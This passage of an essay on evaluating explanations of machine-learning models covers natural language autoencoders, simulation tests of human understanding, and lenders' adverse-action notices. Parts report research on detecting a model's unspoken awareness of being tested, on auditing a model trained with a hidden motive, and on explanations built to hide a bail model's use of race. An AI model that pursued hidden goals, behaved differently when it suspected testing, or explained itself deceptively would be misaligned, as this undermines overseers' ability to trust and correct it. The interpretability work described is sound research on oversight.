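Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation vector, not whether it correctly explains what those activations do. They imagine describing a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the mention of apologetic words. If so, it would do just as well if the part about softening bad news were removed, or replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

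The loan network makes the problem exact. The activations of units A and B are (1, 1) for an applicant who missed a payment and (0, 0) for everyone else. Here are three possible descriptions of (1, 1) for an applicant with adequate pay:

- "The applicant missed a payment."
- "The applicant missed a payment, and unit A will cause a refusal."
- "The applicant missed a payment, and unit B will cause a refusal."

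A reconstructor can recover (1, 1) perfectly from any of these descriptions, even though the claim about A is true and the claim about B is false.

Šekrst and Geld overstate their case in calling the score "completely insensitive" to claims about a state's role. They acknowledge elsewhere that the wording of such a claim can change the reconstruction. If a false claim makes the reconstruction worse, the score will fall. They do show that a reconstruction scores well if it is close to the original activations, whether or not the description is true.

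Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how closely reconstruction depends on whether a description's claims are true by deleting single claims about the input text. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false claims, though both trends were noisy. The verbalisers often made false claims, such as naming a chronicle that did not appear in a text about Korean historical records. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate, even about the text, where errors are easiest to catch.

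Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor of one publicly released autoencoder to choose between competing descriptions of the same activations. It chose the right description over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent rivals that differed in one false claim, it chose the right description only 60.2 per cent of the time, in a sample of 35. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, which puts the result about 1.5 standard errors above chance, so it could easily be luck. Denamganaï attributes the difference to training, which never requires a description to rule out a rival.

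The experiment treats the verbaliser's own description as the true one, so some comparisons may have been between two partly false descriptions. It does help to rule out the possibility that the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code, because having a different model paraphrase the descriptions made little difference to the reconstructed activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

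### The developers' evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on more than reconstruction. They advise readers to look for recurring themes, treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives similar advice, but its subtitle, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", suggests more certainty.

The method has produced useful hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts in English. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some with prompts translated into English but replies still in the original language.

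The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them and using the edits to change the model's activations. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the description to suggest "mouse" and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the new rhyme appeared about half the time.

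In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit did not mention odd numbers. They conclude that the description captures the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld object that the model would respond in the same way if the activations represented its instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

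Successful steering doesn't prove that the description was correct either. In the loan network, the patch through unit D changed a decision by a route that no real applicant activates. Similarly, the vector for changing "rabbit" to "mouse" might influence the rhyme even at a point where the model had not yet planned one. Repeating the edit at points where the description mentions no plan would help rule this out.

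Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also claim that NLAs can detect when a model believes it is being tested but does not say so. They took descriptions from 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested changed the share of flagged transcripts as they expected. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged.

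Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But activations that only registered that a prompt looked artificial would respond the same way, so the results do not show that the model believes it is being tested. The claim that a model "recognised the request as harmful" had the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure is useful for comparing conditions but does not estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

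Šekrst and Geld recommend editing a claim about a state's role, turning the edit into a steering vector and testing whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. Researchers can do this with any model whose activations they can edit, though they still won't know its true goals. Šekrst and Geld therefore seem too pessimistic when they also argue that independent checks are missing where people most need them, such as when a model may be hiding a goal.

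Anthropic avoided that difficulty by using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, automated auditors with an NLA identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors without an NLA. This supports using NLAs to find leads, but the auditors failed in most attempts.

### Looking for causes in decoded text

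In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether an NLA's description reveals what caused an answer. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right option, followed by one question with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and checked whether the answer changed. A language model read the description of Qwen's activations at that square and judged whether the square had influenced the answer.

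In a similar test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had checked only whether the descriptions correctly said that the squares marked right or wrong answers, which is a fact about the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing tested a counterfactual claim about the model.

Scores on their test rose early in training, but further training and changes to the method did not improve them. One of these changes, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones near the end of training, made claims about the text more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague and hedged. On two other tests, scores fell while reconstruction continued to improve. The descriptions did contain real information. For example, Qwen usually identified a writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay.

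*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a similar limit in predictions of how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no more useful for these predictions than a transcript of the conversation alone. The tools' output almost always described both the proposed cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. The NLA's text explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where editing the prompt did change the behaviour.

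Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. This is plausible, because activations record what happened in one run and a network doesn't need to compute its answer to a prompt it never received. Removing a hint and running the model again shows whether the hint changed the answer, and Bazzani and Mossing used this method to establish the correct answers for their own test.

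## Testing whether people understand the model better

People may learn nothing about a model from an explanation that passes every causal test. Examples include a complete list of a network's weights and a correct circuit with hundreds of unnamed parts. To find out whether an explanation improves understanding, researchers have to give it to people and see what they can do with it.

### The units of an explanation

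Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks. A chunk can be a raw feature, such as one entry on a form. It can also be a combination of features that means something to the reader, such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases, or a prototype, which is a typical example. They expect the type of chunk to matter, along with the number of chunks, whether the explanation builds larger chunks from smaller ones, how the chunks combine to produce the output, and how well people understand any uncertainty in the explanation. Counting chunks is little use without considering their type, because one prototype can contain far more information than one feature.

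The bank's risk score from the section on inputs, *s* = 0.6·(*x*₁ OR *x*₂) + 0.3·*x*₃, has three raw features. They are a missed payment in the credit report, a missed payment in the bank's own records, and low pay. Suppose we define a new chunk *M*, "a missed payment in either record". The formula becomes

*s* = 0.6·*M* + 0.3·*x*₃,

which has only two chunks, and their contributions add up. An attribution of 0.6 to *M* and 0.3 to low pay now predicts exactly how far our applicant's score falls if we remove either chunk or both. No attribution to the three raw features could do that, so the choice of chunks affects whether an attribution can be correct as well as how easy it is to read. But a reader who sees only *M* cannot tell that correcting the credit report alone would change nothing.

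New chunks also take effort to learn. Doshi-Velez and Kim presented their list as hypotheses, and in 2019 they tested some of them with Lage and colleagues in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants used sets of rules to work out a system's response, check a suggested response, or say whether a change to the input would matter. Newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated variables did. The effort depends on the reader. A clinician, for example, already thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental conditions and doesn't have to learn that grouping.

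### Contrast, selection and conversation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviews research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, they expect one or two causes instead of all of them, and they adapt what they say to what they think the listener already knows. They also prefer causes to statistics, so a student who asks why they scored 50 per cent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got the same mark.

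Contrast helps with correctness by making the claim more precise, but selecting only some of the causes can make an explanation less correct. Miller describes a short story about a fatal car accident in which more than 20 events and 30 causes lead to the death. People mention only a few of them, and tend to choose causes that are unusual or intentional. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they prefer "faulty seals" to "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although the fire needed both.

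People also prefer simple explanations. In one experiment, participants read about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and nauseous. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had mononucleosis and a stomach virus. This preference is sensible if one cause is more likely than three. But when the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told participants in a similar experiment how common each disease was, they tended to choose the single cause even when the combination was more probable. A simple explanation of a neural network may well be wrong, because networks often contain duplicated parts. In the small network that computes A OR B, for example, the circuit with only unit A was simpler than the correct one.

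An explanation can leave out some causes and still be true. "The shuttle exploded because of faulty seals" is true even though it doesn't mention the oxygen. It would be false if it added that nothing else was needed. Similarly, suppose a loan applicant has a missed payment and low pay, either of which is enough for a refusal. The bank can truthfully say that the missed payment was enough, but the applicant may wrongly infer that they would have been approved without it.

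A measure that Miller describes, by Chockler and Halpern, offers one way to prevent this. The responsibility of a cause for an outcome is

1 / (*N* + 1),

where *N* is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. For an applicant with adequate pay, the refusal already depends on the missed payment, so *N* is 0 and the responsibility is 1. For the applicant with both problems, we would first have to raise their pay, so *N* is 1 and the responsibility is 1/2. An explanation that names only the missed payment but gives its responsibility as 1/2 tells the applicant that something else stands in the way.

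### How a simulation test works

The usual test of understanding is whether people can predict the model's output. In forward simulation, they predict its output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally suggested asking people which change would produce a desired output, but most later studies ask for a prediction instead because it is easier to score.

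A forward simulation test with a baseline works as follows:

1. Show participants some inputs with the model's outputs.
2. Ask them to predict the outputs for new inputs.
3. Show them the first set of inputs again, now with explanations.
4. Ask them to predict the outputs for the new inputs again.

The quantity of interest is

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them.

If participants predict 70 per cent of outputs correctly before reading the explanations and 72 per cent afterwards, the gain is 2 percentage points. A study that reported just the 72 per cent would make the explanations look far more useful than they were.

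Participants can also predict a model's outputs well without understanding the model. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, someone who ignores it and gives the right answer to each question will predict 95 per cent of its outputs. Experimenters can prevent this by testing participants on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs.

An explanation can also reveal the model's output. "The review is negative because the plot is tedious" lets anyone predict the output for that review. One remedy is to test people on different inputs from those the explanations describe. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase and colleagues proposed another remedy, which is to group explanations by whether a predictor can work out the output from the explanation alone, then average the two groups' gains. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations reveal the output and produce a gain of 40 points, while the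 other ten produce none. The ordinary average is 36 points, but the adjusted average is 20. The adjustment reduces the effect of leakage without removing it, so each group's gain is worth reporting too.

### What people learned from algorithmic explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine these controls. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 of their predictions about two kinds of model. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

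The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum of features. Anchor gives conditions that make the same output very likely. The prototype method shows a similar, typical example, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that reverses the output. The composite explanation combines all four. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points. Its first two columns divide the predictions by type of data, and the last two divide the same predictions by type of test.

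| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Before seeing any explanations, participants were right 63 to 71 per cent of the time on average. Only two of the changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records (*p* = 0.014) and prototypes in counterfactual simulation (*p* = 0.032). Even these are weak evidence, because the table contains 20 comparisons. The simplest correction for just the ten comparisons in the first two columns would require *p* to be at most 0.005. The margins of error were mostly 8 to 13 points, so the study doesn't show that the other explanations were useless.

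Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, since nothing else was new. But participants were also repeating the same prediction task on the same examples, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Comparing them with a group that repeated the task without explanations would have shown how much.

In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. Participants then had to predict the output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words. Anchor's explanation didn't help, because a sufficient condition for a positive rating doesn't show what the model will do when that condition is absent. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 participants correctly predicted that the rating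 would become negative.

Other experiments have found that people can learn which feature mattered without learning to predict the model. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* cites a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues in which rule-based explanations helped participants identify the decisive factor in a system's advice but not predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactual explanations helped with neither. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heat maps did very little to help people predict an image classifier's output on new pictures. Many methods have never had such a test. Keane and colleagues found in 2021 that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included any study of users.

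### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to the reasons that language models write for their answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

For each explanation, language models wrote related questions, and three people judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. Chen and colleagues then put the questions to the model that had written the explanation. An explanation's precision is the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual answers. Its generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions it implies answers to, so explanations that apply to a wider range of cases score higher.

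In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca because most people there do not eat pork. Readers would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. On yes-or-no questions that required multi-step reasoning, the average precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. Whether the models wrote their reasons before or after answering made no clear difference. These models are now old, so the figures are of historical interest, but the method is still in use.

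The test can detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent. But the study had no baseline without explanations. The models answered about 76 per cent of the original questions correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanations and gave the right answers might have predicted the models' answers almost as well. We can't be sure, because the models may have been more or less accurate on the related questions.

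Low precision also does not prove that an explanation is false. Chen and colleagues told the annotators to fill gaps in the explanation with their own knowledge. Suppose a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, and a reader infers that the model will answer "yes" for pigs. If the model does not class pigs as omnivores, it will answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. The explanation did not help the reader predict the model's answer, but it may still describe the rule the model followed.

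Later studies have extended the method. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, applied it to longer outputs. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news articles but were much less satisfactory for medical suggestions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has the same predictors work first without the model's explanation and then with it, which adds the baseline that Chen and colleagues left out. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts feature attributions into words so that researchers can compare them with a model's own reasons on the same test.

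### Language models in place of people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use software instead of participants to make the predictions. An early example, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), trained an algorithm to do the participant's task and checked that the algorithm did relatively well with the explanations that had helped people, including those in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

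Chen and colleagues tested whether language models could replace their annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which chance agreement scores 0:

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-3 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 for the second task because it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. This offers limited reassurance, since people agreed only slightly more often than chance on that task. In half of these experiments, GPT-4 was also predicting its own answers, and it may have relied partly on the same knowledge it had used to answer, which a human reader would lack.

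In *ConSim* (2025), Poché and colleagues used several language models to test concept-based explanations and found that the models ranked the explanation methods consistently. That makes the results repeatable, but models that agree with each other can still differ from people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also used language models as readers. It concluded that a model's explanations of itself generally do help to predict its behaviour, despite failures such as GPT-5.2's stated reason for its choice in the moral dilemma.

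Results like these show that an explanation contains useful information, but they are weaker evidence that a person could use it. A language model can keep track of 300 features in an attribution. The number and form of chunks matter because people can't. Before paying for a study, researchers might reasonably drop any explanation that software can't use to predict the model, but they still need to test the rest with people.

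### Liking, trusting and predicting

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing them, but it is unreliable because people judge their own understanding poorly. Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and locks. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain step by step how the devices worked. Warren and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 with a system that predicted whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Participants were more satisfied with explanations that the driver would have been within the limit if he had drunk less than with explanations that gave the amount he drank as the cause. Both kinds improved participants' predictions equally.

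Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between an explanation's precision and how plausible people thought it was. The raters' plausibility judgements correlated with each other at 0.39, so noise in the ratings does not explain the result.

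People can prefer an explanation that leads them to worse predictions, as an invented example shows. A bank's model refuses every applicant who has moved house in the past year and ignores their debts. It refuses an applicant who has large debts and has just moved. One group of readers sees the explanation "because of the applicant's debts" and rates it 6 out of 7 on average. Another group sees "because the applicant has just moved" and rates it 3, since that seems a poor reason to refuse a loan. Both groups then predict the model's decisions on four versions of the application.

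| Debts | Moved recently? | Model's decision | Prediction from "debts" | Prediction from "just moved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Small | Yes | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Large | No | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Small | No | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The popular explanation gets two of the four rows right, and the unpopular one gets all four. If the test had used only the first and last rows, both would have scored perfectly. A simulation test on ordinary applicants could also fail to distinguish the two explanations if people with large debts also tended to move often.

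In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then deliberately generated explanations that reproduced its decisions closely but cited correlated features instead. People with relevant expertise were more willing to trust the model when they saw these explanations. The explanations predicted the model's outputs well, so an ordinary forward simulation test would not have exposed them, but a test that changed a defendant's race and kept the other features fixed would have.

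Predicting a model is also different from making good decisions with its help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that how well people predicted the AI's decisions from its explanations did not indicate how well they would make the decisions themselves with its help. Their trust in the system and preference for it did not indicate this either. These results are a reason not to use simulation to show that an explanation improves decisions, but simulation remains a reasonable test of whether people can anticipate the model.

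Explanations may make people less careful. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

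Experiments with newer language models have found much the same. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, though people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations written by AI strengthened people's belief in false headlines more than an incorrect label alone did.

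Many of the explanations in these experiments argue that an answer is right rather than describe how the model reached it. The experiments therefore show how easily people trust a convincing argument, but not what happens when people receive a correct account of the model. A developer who measured trust or acceptance would still have rated the deceptive explanations a success.

### Must an explanation be true?

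Philosophers disagree about whether being understandable is part of what makes an explanation good or a separate condition for using it. On a traditional view, an explanation has to be true, a requirement called factivity. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher defended this view for neural networks in 2021. They argue that an explanation is still an explanation when it becomes more complex, so a full account of a network's weights and operations explains its output even if nobody can follow it.

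Páez rejects this as a goal for research on AI. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote that "Explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. Rudin's argument applies to surrogate models, which give an output for every input, but not to statements that cover only part of what the model does. For example, "Without the missed payment, the network would have approved this application" can be entirely true even though it leaves out almost everything about the network.

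Páez also argues that nobody can verify a true description of a deep network's computation, because its hidden layers are inaccessible and many different sets of weights would fit the training data equally well. But anyone who has the network can read the weights it uses, so this would be a problem only for someone who had just the training data. The remaining uncertainty is about which simpler account of those weights to prefer.

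Páez's positive proposal is more persuasive. He suggests seeking understanding instead of explanations, and he treats understanding as an ability. A student understands that carbon dioxide causes global warming once they can work out what would happen under different conditions, rather than just recite the fact. Similarly, a person understands a model if they can say what it would do in other circumstances, improve it, or even exploit it. A short decision tree can give them this ability without being strictly true of the network. It only has to be "true enough", a phrase Páez borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

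How demanding this standard is depends on which abilities we test. The readers who blamed the applicant's debts could predict the bank's decisions about ordinary applicants, so by a test limited to those applicants, they understood the model. They would fail a test that included applicants with large debts who have not moved, because their explanation is false. The more kinds of change a person has to be able to predict, the closer to true an explanation must be to count as "true enough". A surrogate can also support a strictly true statement, such as "this tree gives the same decision as the network for 95 per cent of applicants like these", as long as readers don't take it for a description of how the network decides.

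In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) study how readers interpret explanations. They call an explanation successful if it leaves the reader with a coherent mental model, one that further observations of the AI do not contradict. On this view, correctness is useful but not necessary. A contradiction is not a failure either, because the reader can revise their mental model and test it again.

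Jacovi and colleagues show how a correct explanation can produce a false belief. A classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation correctly states that the model detected whiskers. The reader assumes that it detected the cat's whiskers, but it had mistaken blades of grass for them. The explanation didn't include what caused the model to detect whiskers, so the reader guessed. That guess will fail on a photograph with similar grass and no whiskers. They therefore want explanations to state what in the input mattered, how the model represented it, and what would have happened otherwise.

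Coherence is not enough to show that an explanation is correct, because whether someone finds a contradiction depends on where and how long they look. If two programs produce the same outputs by different steps, a reader who confuses them will never find a contradiction by testing inputs. The mistake matters to an engineer who wants to change one of the steps, though not to someone who only wants to predict the outputs.

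Treating truth and intelligibility as separate requirements is clearer, since an explanation can meet one without the other and they need different tests. But Jacovi and colleagues' argument still affects how to test for truth, because someone who misreads a correct explanation can come away with a false belief about the model, as the loan officer might with a Shapley value. An evaluator can check for this by asking readers to predict, in their own words, what the model would do if particular things changed, and then making those changes to the model to see whether the readers were right.

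## Testing whether the explanation serves its field of use

An explanation can be true of a model and help people predict its outputs but still be useless to the people who asked for it. A doctor deciding whether to order a brain scan gains little from a correct account of how the model weighs age against memory scores. To be useful in a field, an explanation has to use concepts that people there can act on, such as a test result or an overdue payment, rather than the activation of a numbered unit. It also has to answer the question they need to settle. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what to correct, a doctor needs to know which test to order next, and an auditor needs to know whether the model has a goal that its developers never intended.

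Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation, with real users on their real task, tests both demands directly.

### Why experts' agreement is not the test

Asking experts in the field whether an explanation makes sense to them measures its plausibility. Their judgment is least reliable as a test of correctness when the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A correct explanation of such a model will look wrong to an expert, who may accept an incorrect one instead.

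During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that such networks relied partly on irrelevant features, such as the text markers that hospitals put on X-rays, and did much worse on images from other hospitals. If a network used a marker, a heat map that highlighted the marker explained the network more accurately than one that highlighted the lungs, though a radiologist would probably have preferred the second.

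If a radiologist objects to a heat map, either the map or the model may be at fault. Erasing the highlighted marker and rerunning the model helps to tell which. If the output changes, the map was right and the radiologist has found a fault in the model. Once a causal test has supported an explanation, experts' objections are valuable mainly as evidence about the model.

Some developers train models to produce explanations that match what people have marked as relevant. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this also changes what the models rely on. They trained networks to name garments in pictures of clothing placed on photographic backgrounds. The training pictures also included hints to the answer, such as a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole picture. They tested the networks on pictures in which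 these hints were random.

Two of their training methods altered the pictures. One showed the network the garment without its background, and the other discouraged confident answers when the garment was missing. Two more worked on the heat maps, one by penalising any highlighting outside the garment and the other by rewarding maps that matched its outline.

Training on the heat maps made them look much better, increasing a measure of how much highlighting fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. But it raised accuracy with random hints by at most 1.6 points, while altering the pictures raised it by up to 4.8 points. Neither better-looking maps nor greater robustness reliably came with higher scores on perturbation tests of faithfulness, so plausibility, robustness and faithfulness each needed a separate test.

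The gains in accuracy are best-case figures, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each training method by its results on the same test pictures. Removing the background worked best against shortcuts that it could separate from the garment, and less well against the tint, which covered the garment too. On pictures where the hints still worked, accuracy often fell after training, so a developer who tested only on such pictures might have rejected the better network.

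Dembinsky and colleagues also measured reliance on the shortcut directly, without using any heat map:

foreground preference = accuracy on the garment alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone.

A network that names 80 per cent of garments correctly without the shortcut, and 30 per cent from the shortcut alone, scores 50 points. A negative score means the network does better with the shortcut than with the garment. An expert could not have learned this from heat maps.

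### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

American law gives lenders a duty to explain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and its implementing rules, known as Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out what this means in its official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

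- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- The lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".
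- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- If an application passes an automated score and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from the person's assessment.

The rule about the age of a car explicitly puts correctness ahead of plausibility. Regulation B's sample forms, in a copy published by CustomsMobile, include a similar warning that choosing the closest reason on a list is not enough. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

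Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind the notices. Congress expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions, which works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. The notices should also help applicants improve their applications and correct errors in their records. A notice that truthfully names a factor the applicant cannot usefully change could help prevent discrimination without helping the applicant.

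### Choosing the principal reasons

The regulation does not give a formula for deciding which reasons are principal. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure proposed by researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to assign each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

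Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the notice with the highest value of

Corr( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with the factors in *D* replaced), |*N* ∩ *D*| / *k* ),

where *s* is the log-odds of default that the model predicts, *N* is the set of *k* factors that the notice names, and *D* is a random group of factors that take their values from the reference profile. A notice does well if the predicted risk falls furthest when *D* contains many of its factors. If there are *m* factors in total, the chance of drawing a particular group is proportional to 1 / [C(*m*, |*D*|) · |*D*| · (*m* − |*D*|)], where C(*m*, |*D*|) is the number of groups of that size. With four factors, each group of one or three is twice as likely as each pair. Written this way, the bank's procedure is a version of the faithfulness correlation test, and its choices are open to question.

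One choice is the reference profile. Suppose the log-odds of default fall by 0.1 for each year of credit history and rise by 0.04 for each percentage point of available credit in use. Our applicant has three years of history and is using 60 per cent of their available credit.

| Reference profile | Share due to credit history | Share due to credit in use |
|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: 4 years, 30 per cent | 0.1 | 1.2 |
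| Very strong: 25 years, 20 per cent | 2.2 | 1.6 |

When our applicant is compared with the very strong profile, the main reason for refusal is a short credit history. But the barely approved applicant has only one more year of history, so using less credit would help our applicant more. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and should show where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor.

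The purpose of helping applicants supports this argument better than the regulation does. The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, but the other uses the average among all applicants. The law therefore permits lenders to use a reference near the threshold but doesn't require it.

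The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds only when both are present. Overdue payments add 3 and recent applications for credit add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The table compares this with a variant in which either of the first two factors is enough to add the 4.

| Factor | Shapley value in both cases | Fall if corrected alone, when the penalty needs both | Fall if corrected alone, when either is enough |
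|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The notice has room for two reasons, and in both cases it lists overdue payments and recent applications. Suppose the applicant is 3.5 above the limit for approval. Correcting both listed factors would be enough for approval, but correcting only one would not. If the penalty applies only when a short history and high credit use occur together, correcting either of those would also have been enough, but the notice mentions neither. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

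Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but when either of two factors is enough to trigger the penalty, both would score 0, even though together they account for the largest part of the risk. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the treatment of joint effects open. They argue that a lender who uses Shapley values should say why a factor's share of the total ought to decide what the applicant is told, but they do not claim that the values are wrong. In this example, the lender could name all four factors without exceeding the CFPB's suggested limit, but many models use more.

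The CFPB also accepts any method that gives results substantially similar to those of its two example methods. A lender could compare its Shapley notices with notices from one of those two, but both require a separate score for each factor, as on a traditional scorecard that adds up points. A model in which factors act together has no such scores until someone decides how to divide the joint effects, so the lender would have to assume an answer to the question in dispute before making the comparison.

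### The law in 2026

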